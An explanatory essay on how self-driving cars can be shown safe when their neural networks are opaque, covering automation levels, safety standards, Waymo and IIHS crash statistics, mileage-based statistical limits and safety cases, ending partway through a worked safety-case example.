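# How self-driving cars are shown to be safe when no one fully understands how they drive

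## What a self-driving car does and which parts nobody can explain

A self-driving car is a car whose hardware and software do all the driving for at least part of a trip. Engineers call that hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). Cameras, and in many designs radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), send data to a computer that steers, accelerates and brakes. Waymo, the American market leader in robotaxis, had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

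Neural networks handle much of the driving. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. No developer writes the rule for yielding to a cyclist, so even if the car yields reliably, its developers may be unable to say why it yielded on a given occasion or whether it will yield at a junction unlike any in the training data. A driving system is opaque when people cannot trace its individual decisions to reasons well enough to predict its behavior in new situations.

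### The driving task, and who must notice a failure

The usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines the driving task as the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker means the system to work, so a claim that a system is safe means little until its maker has stated the domain. In one of the document's examples, a vehicle operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

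SAE's six levels of driving automation divide the driving task between person and machine. For safety, the useful distinction between levels is who must notice when something goes wrong.

| SAE level | What the system does while it is on | Who must notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver |
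| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task inside its domain | The system, which then asks a person to take over; that person must also notice obvious faults such as a burst tire |
| 4 | Does the whole task inside its domain and can bring the car to a safe stop | The system |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled human could drive | The system |

At Level 2, which is what most people mean by driver assistance, the human is still the driver and must watch the road. At Level 3, the person becomes a fallback user, who may look away but must respond if the system asks them to take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear without watching it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it makes the request. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to respond, although remote staff may help, for example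 by telling a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag.

The levels do not measure safety. The maker assigns the level based on the design, and a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still officially the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have several. The right-hand column of the table also leaves out a difficulty at Levels 3 and above. A system can report a dead camera, but if every part works and the network wrongly predicts what another driver will do, there may be no fault for the system to detect.

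### One left turn in two designs

On June 3, 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, attempted an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. In such a turn, the car has no green arrow and must cross the path of oncoming traffic. Cruise's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, follows the stages of a modular system, in which separate components do different parts of the driving.

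1. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects. Here the list included an oncoming car doing about 40 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns where the limit was 25.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the path of the Cruise car.
3. Planning picks a path and a speed. A safety feature that Cruise called the reflexive planner called for hard braking in mid-turn, to avoid a front-end collision.
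4. Control converts the plan into steering and brake commands, and the car stopped.

The oncoming car then left its lane, went straight and struck the Cruise car's right rear. Shepardson (2022) reported that two people were injured. Cruise had completed more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns without another incident of this kind. It suspended these turns, updated the software on all 80 vehicles and concluded that the new version would have taken a path that avoided the crash.

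An engineer working on a modular system can locate an error by reading the output each module passes to the next. Cruise said its car had predicted the other driver's path wrongly and reacted too weakly when that driver changed course. But the prediction module is often a neural network itself, as *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes, and an engineer who finds a wrong prediction may not be able to explain why the network made it. Cruise described the crash at length, but in the form's field for the cause of the defect it entered "NR", for "not reported".

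Modules also have drawbacks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good plans, and that each handover between modules discards some of the sensor data's information. Errors in early modules also carry over into later ones.

An end-to-end system avoids the handovers by using one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes a Waymo research model of this type called EMMA. It takes in camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and a command such as "turn left", and it outputs waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next. In the San Francisco turn, it would take in pictures of the speeding car and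 perhaps output a row of waypoints ending in mid-junction. Between the input and output are layers of numbers, and nobody has labeled any of them "the other car will turn right". The engineer can inspect the input and output, and can also rerun the scene with the other car slower, or one lane over, to see how the waypoints change. These tests show what the output depends on, but only in the scenes somebody thought to try.

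Few current systems are that bare. Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an overloaded term, because many systems called that still produce intermediate outputs that people can read, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. UniAD, a well-known research design, still has stages that detect, track and predict, but its developers train them all to serve the final plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls such designs "modular end-to-end" and says they ease the problem of interpretation. They ease it only partly. An engineer can read the path that such a system predicts for an oncoming car, but if the planning stage also receives unlabeled numbers, a sensible prediction does not establish that the plan relied on it.

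### Three gaps in understanding

The complaint that nobody understands how these cars drive covers three problems, which can occur separately. The developer may be unable to trace a decision to a reason. The regulator may be unable to audit the decision, because the company holds the evidence or because the evidence is in a form that outsiders cannot check. The person who must watch the car and take over may be unable to anticipate the decision in time.

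Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front, can surprise the driver supervising it even when engineers understand why it failed. SAE International gives the example of a driver who notices that the feature is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. A driver who first encounters this on a motorway ramp has no warning. Engineers can easily explain the failure, because a forward-facing sensor can stop detecting the car ahead when the road bends, and an inspector could reproduce it on a test track.

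In the Cruise case, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had less information than the developer. Cruise could replay the turn, name the component that braked and test a remedy. NHTSA learned all this from Cruise, in meetings and in a form that Cruise filled in. The form includes Cruise's conclusion that the new software would have avoided the crash, but not the test behind it. Regulators elsewhere have addressed the issue in general terms, and a United Nations working group's draft list of AI risks in vehicles, indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes black-box behavior.

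The gap in understanding can also be the developer's alone. For example, an end-to-end network might drive a shuttle round one campus at walking pace. Its developers may not know which features of a scene make it stop, while an attendant who has ridden the same loop for months knows exactly when it will. A regulator could audit the shuttle by checking its speed limiter, braking distance and test records, without asking why it made a particular stop. The attendant's knowledge comes from habit and would be little use on a new route.

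A remedy for one gap may therefore leave the others open. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (March 2026) predicts that supervised end-to-end driving will turn the human from an operator into a safety supervisor, and it lists an interface that makes the car's intent clear as one condition for wide use. A screen that shows the intended path helps the supervisor but explains nothing to the developer. Models that state reasons for their driving, such as the Alpamayo family described in NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026), are aimed mainly at developers and regulators.

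### Why the older safety standards do not fit

Carmakers had a method for showing that software was safe well before they used neural networks to steer. ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A team lists the hazardous events and rates each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the situation and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings set an integrity level, which determines how rigorous the work must be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists the evidence that the standard then requires for software components: written safety requirements, verification of each unit, and tests of the units together. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*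 (2025) identifies clauses that also require designers to be able to trace software safety requirements to the software's architecture. For example, the requirement that an electric window reverse when it meets resistance can be traced to a module, then to specific lines of code, and then to a test that an auditor can repeat.

Learned behavior breaks this chain at both ends. Engineers train a network to recognize pedestrians because they cannot write down what every pedestrian looks like, so the full requirement does not exist on paper. No particular lines of code carry it out either, since the behavior is spread across the network's weights. According to Ullrich and colleagues, assumptions that an engineer would once have written in a specification are now implicit in the network's architecture and training data, and the test data stand in for a statement of where the system may operate.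 They add that further training changes the weights and so makes earlier proofs obsolete. A developer who retrains a driving network therefore has to gather evidence about the whole network again, whereas a programmer who changes one module of ordinary code can recheck just that module and its connections.

A second mismatch concerns what counts as a hazard. ISO 26262 covers faults, but Cruise reported no broken part. ISO 21448, published in 2022 and known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from function that *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls "correct but inadequate". Examples would be a working sensor blinded by low sun, or a prediction that fails when another driver breaks the rules. The standard calls for design measures, testing and follow-up once the cars are on the road, but treats traceability as only "desirable".

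ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives carmakers guidance on neural networks in particular. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI components and extends ISO 21448 to cover their insufficiencies. Much of the new material covers how developers should specify, design, verify and maintain datasets, and what must happen before a retrained network goes back on the road. An annex discusses what counts as a "software unit" inside a neural network. The document acknowledges that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk, so it asks each project to make its own argument, with evidence, that its AI components are safe.

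This changes what an engineer has to show. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the change as a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and the tools. It also objects that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late, because that document assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. Nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. The problem is probably worse for an end-to-end system, because its AI component does nearly all of the driving.

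### Who runs what in late 2026

Waymo runs a Level 4 service on a mixed design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model trained end to end, with corrections passing back through the entire chain. The model also produces objects, their attributes and road elements in a form that engineers and other software can check. A separate layer in the car, itself partly AI, then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says it will not merge everything into a single black box. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post the same day includes the test results behind his claim, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants would favor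 the company's head start.

In a speaker profile published with the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, describes the Full Self-Driving system as an end-to-end network that uses only cameras. Teslarati reported in October 2025 that the company has built tools to make the network easier to interpret and test, including one that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that both companies now train end to end, so the contrast between them is narrower than their publicity suggests. They differ more clearly in the sensors they use and in what Waymo puts around the network.

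Tesla also operates at two levels at once. Owners of its cars use Full Self-Driving as driver assistance and must supervise it, so they have to anticipate what the network will do. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla does not expect to let owners stop supervising before the second quarter of 2027, and then only in cars that join its robotaxi fleet. Robotaxi passengers do not have to anticipate what the network will do. Tesla says its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026).

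The British company Wayve sells an end-to-end system to carmakers including Nissan, as its chief executive, Alex Kendall, discussed in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Axios describes the Canadian developer Waabi as taking the same approach.

None of these companies can give a full account of why its networks drive as they do. Five views compete on how anyone could still show such cars to be safe:

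- The driving record is the proof, and a car that crashes less than human drivers over enough miles is safe whatever happens inside the network.
- The manufacturer must set out a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough, and independent auditors must test it.
- Engineers must surround the learned driver with limits simple enough to check, and a separate component must enforce them on the road.
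- A human who watches the road and can take over makes the car safe enough.
- Nobody can show the car to be safe until people understand the system well enough to predict what it will do in situations it has not met.

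## The view that the driving record is the proof

People who hold that the driving record is the proof would judge a self-driving car the way human drivers are judged, whose thinking is also opaque. A driving examiner watches an applicant for perhaps half an hour and doesn't ask how the applicant's brain tells a cyclist from a signpost. After that, insurers, courts and licensing offices judge the driver by crashes, claims and violations. Supporters of this view would divide a self-driving car's crashes by the miles it drove and compare the rate with that of human drivers on the same roads. They do not think anyone has to explain the network's reasoning first. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

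They also point to the harm done by waiting. After about 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days, and it cited medical professionals who call such a record a public health breakthrough. If the estimate is right, a regulator who keeps the cars off the road until somebody can explain how they drive is accepting more injuries.

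### Waymo's crash rates

The newest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles, driven on public roads with no human driver in the car. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 87% to 99%.

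Waymo has since published data through June 2026, covering 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

| Outcome of the crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
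|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 437 | about 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts in the table follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals include random variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the true uncertainty is larger.

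The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes (88 compared with 169), which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the difference (9 compared with 13) is too small to rule out chance.

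Waymo estimates the human benchmark in several steps. It starts with police crash records and mileage for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and each of them contributes to the human mileage. Finally, it divides the police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, which raises the injury benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

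### Checks from outside the company

Waymo chose these methods, did the analysis and supplied the mileage. It answers that journals have reviewed the methods, that federal rules require it to report the crashes, and that it publishes the report numbers and mileage so others can repeat the calculations.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes under manual control left 736. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a prominent name. They answered yes or maybe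 for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile.

Reading accounts in this way is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as a yes, which works against Waymo. They also addressed the common suspicion that robotaxis avoid hitting others but brake so abruptly that others hit them. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, although the uncertainty range for the second figure just includes no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covered every operator and found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle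 about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them.

These checks are only partly independent of the companies. IIHS used Waymo's mileage, and the operators write the crash accounts. Jang had a language model classify the accounts and told it to rely only on where the vehicles touched. Its answers drifted toward the operators' framing, so it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle. Airbag deployments and serious injuries depend less on how a company words its report, and Waymo's reductions for these are at least as large.

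Other companies provide even less data to check. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in usable form, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for its rivals. Tesla has announced that its unsupervised robotaxis have driven 380,000 miles, but that is too few to show much about their safety, since human drivers would have had between one and two police-reported crashes over that distance.

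The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims instead of police reports. People file these claims against a driver they hold responsible, so claims come closer to measuring fault than Waymo's crash counts, which include all crashes regardless of who caused them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) reports that in the first study, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars drew no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property-damage claims for privately insured cars from the same zip codes. In a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars drew 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with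 only recent models, which have better safety equipment than the average car, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The injury figure is imprecise because it comes from only two claims, and Waymo employees co-wrote both studies. But Swiss Re has a reason to get the numbers right, because an insurer that underestimates claims loses money.

### Which humans, on which roads

The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than who wrote the study. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's figure is corrected for unreported crashes and reflects the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. The IIHS figure lacks that correction and includes Oakland and the surrounding area. In Phoenix, the two benchmarks are 1.95 and 1.33, a gap about the size of the correction for unreported crashes.

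Comparing Waymo's latest injury rates, which include every alleged injury, with IIHS's uncorrected benchmarks is a deliberately harsh test. Waymo's rates are still 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate than average human drivers in these places, but the reduction could be anywhere from about half to more than four-fifths.

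Some of the reduction comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million carried passengers, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half the miles were still empty in autumn 2025. Among the more severe crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of those involving driverless cars. When the driverless car had someone in it, the figure was 44%. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

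Waymo's best reply is that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This answers the suspicion that empty seats explain the whole result. But the 82% is a reduction per mile, including miles driven empty, so a city can't use it to work out how many crashes each passenger trip will bring. If half the miles are empty, the reduction per mile with a passenger is about 64%, compared with people driving themselves.

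People also disagree about which human driver is the right standard. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a driverless fleet "safe". Defenders of the driving record answer that these are the drivers now on the road, so comparing against the average shows what happens when a robotaxi replaces a typical driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. For similar reasons, it cannot adjust its benchmark for time of day. None of its five markets gets much snow, so its record doesn't show how safely its cars drive in snow.

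### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even a long record contains few of them. Suppose that a car's true rate is p deaths per mile, and that deaths occur independently of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). If the car completes enough death-free miles that this chance falls to 5%, a rate as high as p becomes implausible, and statisticians say that the rate is below p with 95% confidence. For any level of confidence C, setting e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

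n = −ln(1 − C) / p

To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes deaths no more often than human drivers do, it must drive, without a death, almost exactly the distance over which human drivers would cause three. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated this distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance was 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

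The US death rate has changed little since. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, which puts the requirement at 250 million miles, and 1.06 for the first half of 2025, which puts it at 283 million. Both rates cover all roads and count deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer match. Human drivers in Waymo's four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, the requirement falls to about 136 million miles.

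Waymo has driven twice that distance, but the formula applies only to a record with no deaths. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one fatal crash and 6.3 after two. By June 2026, companies had reported to NHTSA two deaths in crashes involving automated vehicles, according to the California Assembly. A single fleet with two fatal crashes, whoever was to blame, would need about 285 million miles to show that its rate was below the human rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to report on deaths separately.

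Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths, and a car that was 20% safer would cause 2.4. Nobody could detect that difference, because chance often moves such a count by one or two. The difference becomes detectable with enough driving, because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the miles, while random variation grows only with their square root. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement would require about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by their fleet of 100 cars. They concluded that developers could not prove cars safe by test driving before selling them.

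That conclusion still holds for small improvements. But if a car cuts deaths by 80%, the same kind of calculation puts the distance needed at less than 600 million miles at the 2016 rate, and roughly half that at the rate for city streets. A large commercial fleet can drive that far. So Kalra and Paddock's result is a much stronger objection to a new company with a few test cars than to Waymo.

### New software, hidden dangers and exposure

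The formula is also valid only if the driver stays the same. Each software update changes the driver somewhat, so miles driven before the update are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that recent miles dominate the total because its fleet has grown so fast, and that researchers have long pooled data on different makers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking.

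The driving record is fairly good evidence of whether a software update has made injuries more common. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would drive 24 million miles on a version used for six weeks. They would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance at their present rate and 90 at the human rate, so the company would soon notice if an update made them as dangerous as human drivers. It would not notice if deaths rose to the human rate, because even human drivers would average only about half a fatal crash over that distance.

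An average can also hide a dangerous situation. If a car is 50 times as dangerous as a human driver in circumstances that make up one mile in 10,000, that flaw adds only 0.5% of the human crash rate to the car's average, which is too little for any crash statistics to detect. Waymo's failures around stopped school buses and in construction zones became known while its overall figures remained excellent. The record can be hard to interpret even in common situations. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. With only slightly more miles, Kusano and colleagues found about 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had, so the result for a single type of crash can depend on which crashes researchers count.

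The comparison with human drivers is weakest here. An examiner can learn something from a half-hour test because other people's driving gives a good idea of how an applicant who can park and merge will handle situations the test leaves out. There is no comparable experience with a new network. The cars in a fleet also share software, so they can all fail at once, whereas one person's bad habit affects only one car. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the road in several parts of the city. The formula assumes that failures are independent, and correlated failures like this make a hundred million miles by one fleet weaker evidence than the formula implies.

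Finally, the public has to accept the risk before the record exists. California now requires a company to drive 50,000 miles with a human test driver before it can apply to run ordinary cars without one. Even a system with 100 times the human death rate would have about a 95% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. Waymo cites RAND modeling in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But that result depends on the cars being at least slightly safer, and the first ones released have no record to show that they are. Waymo says it judges whether a release is safe enough from its safety case, a structured argument that it completes before release, and uses crash data as a later check.

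### What the record adds to prior belief

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the underlying problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), when people were worried about software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Regulators wanted some aircraft functions to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, a single test system would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to show that.

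They also considered how well a clean record predicts future driving. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t miles without a failure, the probability of driving another s miles without one is t / (t + s). A fleet that has gone 275 million miles without a death therefore has only an even chance of going another 275 million without one. For 95% confidence, the past record must be 19 times as long as the distance being predicted. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the record, such as knowledge of how engineers built and tested the system.

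Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for including such knowledge without exaggerating it. Bayesian inference in general starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence comes in, but few assessors can honestly state a probability for every possible death rate. The conservative version requires only one statement, for example that the probability is θ that the death rate is no higher than some very low value ε. Many detailed beliefs are compatible with that statement, and the method uses the one that makes a clean record least convincing. In this worst case, the car's death rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above the limit p, where a car that fails the standard has the best chance of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least:

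θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car's death rate is no higher than ε needs about 76 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that it is no higher than p. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million miles, more than in the original calculation, and one who starts out 10% sure needs 524 million.

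Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They argued that earlier estimates of the miles required had ignored what engineers know before testing starts. The 90% is hard to justify for an opaque system. In a conventional design, an assessor can examine the logic and find reasons to expect few failures. When nobody can trace the network's decisions, the assessor must rely on test results, the developer's processes or independent safeguards around the network. People who want the driving record to be the whole proof cannot use this method, because it depends on evidence from outside the record.

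### Whether minor crashes can stand in for deaths

Defenders of the driving record can also make up for the small number of deaths by counting more frequent events. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one fatal crash for every 184 police-reported crashes. If the two rise and fall together, a fleet can demonstrate its safety in far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's own figures, demonstrating a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries, compared with 11 billion for deaths.

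There is decent evidence for the substitution. Waymo's crash reductions do not shrink as crashes become more severe, and the largest is for serious injuries and deaths combined, though that figure comes from about three crashes. The cars also avoid several of the main causes of fatal crashes, including speeding, drunk driving and phone use. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are Waymo's own simulations of crashes that humans caused, so they can show that the software avoids human mistakes but not that it makes no new ones.

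The main evidence against this is that automated cars have a different mix of crashes. Jang found that turns across another vehicle's path accounted for less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were also much rarer. Both types can be severe, so the different mix may well be an improvement, but it means that the human ratio of one fatal crash in 184 may not hold for automated cars. Very minor contacts are an even weaker guide, and in 41% of the Waymo collisions for which the company estimated severity, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

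A self-driving car can also cause serious harm through a flaw that has not caused minor crashes first. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. A human driver would very probably have known that someone was under the car. The software did not detect this, and a count of earlier minor crashes would not have revealed the flaw.

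Injury crashes are therefore a reasonable substitute for fatal ones when the same mistakes cause both, such as failing to yield at an intersection, but a poor one when the failure is peculiar to the software or the road is faster. Waymo's published comparison still leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles to support firm conclusions. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 64 Waymo crashes they counted, but at the ratio of deaths to crashes among human drivers, they would have expected only about a third of a death.

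## The view that the manufacturer must argue its case and be audited

A new driving system has no record when its maker first wants to put it on the road without a driver. Supporters of an audited argument want the maker to first explain in writing why it believes the car is safe enough, and they want outsiders to look for flaws in its reasoning. Engineers call this document a safety case. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people, and the nuclear, rail and aerospace industries use them too.

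A safety case suits opaque systems because it can draw on any kind of evidence, including sensor physics, test results, crash data and checks on how the company trains its networks. The manufacturer doesn't have to explain the network, but it does have to state where its explanation ends and it relies on other evidence. An unconvinced assessor can then ask for more evidence for a particular step in the argument, which isn't possible with a crash rate. A good safety case could also supply the prior knowledge that conservative Bayesian inference needs.

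### One claim, worked through

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes work". Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is a rule that connects evidence, or a set of smaller claims, to a larger claim by giving the reason they support it. A case also needs a stated context and a list of assumptions. Engineers use "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim if it were right.

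Suppose a maker claims that its car yields to pedestrians at unmarked crossings at night. (At many American junctions, pedestrians have the right of way even without a painted crosswalk.) That claim is too vague to test, so the maker specifies that on dry streets with a 25 mph limit, the car fails to yield in at most 1 in 500 encounters with a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross. This figure and the others in the example are invented. The maker argues that the car will yield if its developers gave it the right rule, its sensors detect the person in time, its network signals the car to slow down and its brakes work, and each of these conditions becomes a sub-claim.

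| Sub-claim | Evidence | Can an assessor inspect the reasons? | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: the developers have correctly stated when the car must yield | Traffic law and expert review | Yes, in the written requirement | A local rule that the team missed |
| Sensing: the sensors register a person in dark clothing at 60 feet | Measurements on a test track at night | Yes, in the physics of the sensor | A dirty lens, or a parked van that hides the person |
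| Decision: the network slows the car in all but 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 night encounters without a failure | No, the sub-claim rests on test results | Pedestrians unlike those in the tests, or a retrained network |
| Braking: the car stops in time once the network asks it to | Design documents, fault tests and stopping distances | Yes, in the design of the brakes | Worn tires |

Anyone can check the 60-foot figure. A car traveling at 25 mph covers 18 feet during a half-second computing delay and another 42 feet while braking at half the acceleration of gravity. If a wet road cuts the braking to three-tenths of gravity, the car needs 88 feet, so the maker has limited the claim to dry streets.

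No such calculation supports the decision sub-claim. An assessor cannot look up the rule for yielding in a network's weights, so the maker has to count successful encounters. 3,000 encounters without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. That is half of the 1 in 500 failure rate that the top claim allows, which leaves the other half for failures in the rule, the sensors and the brakes.

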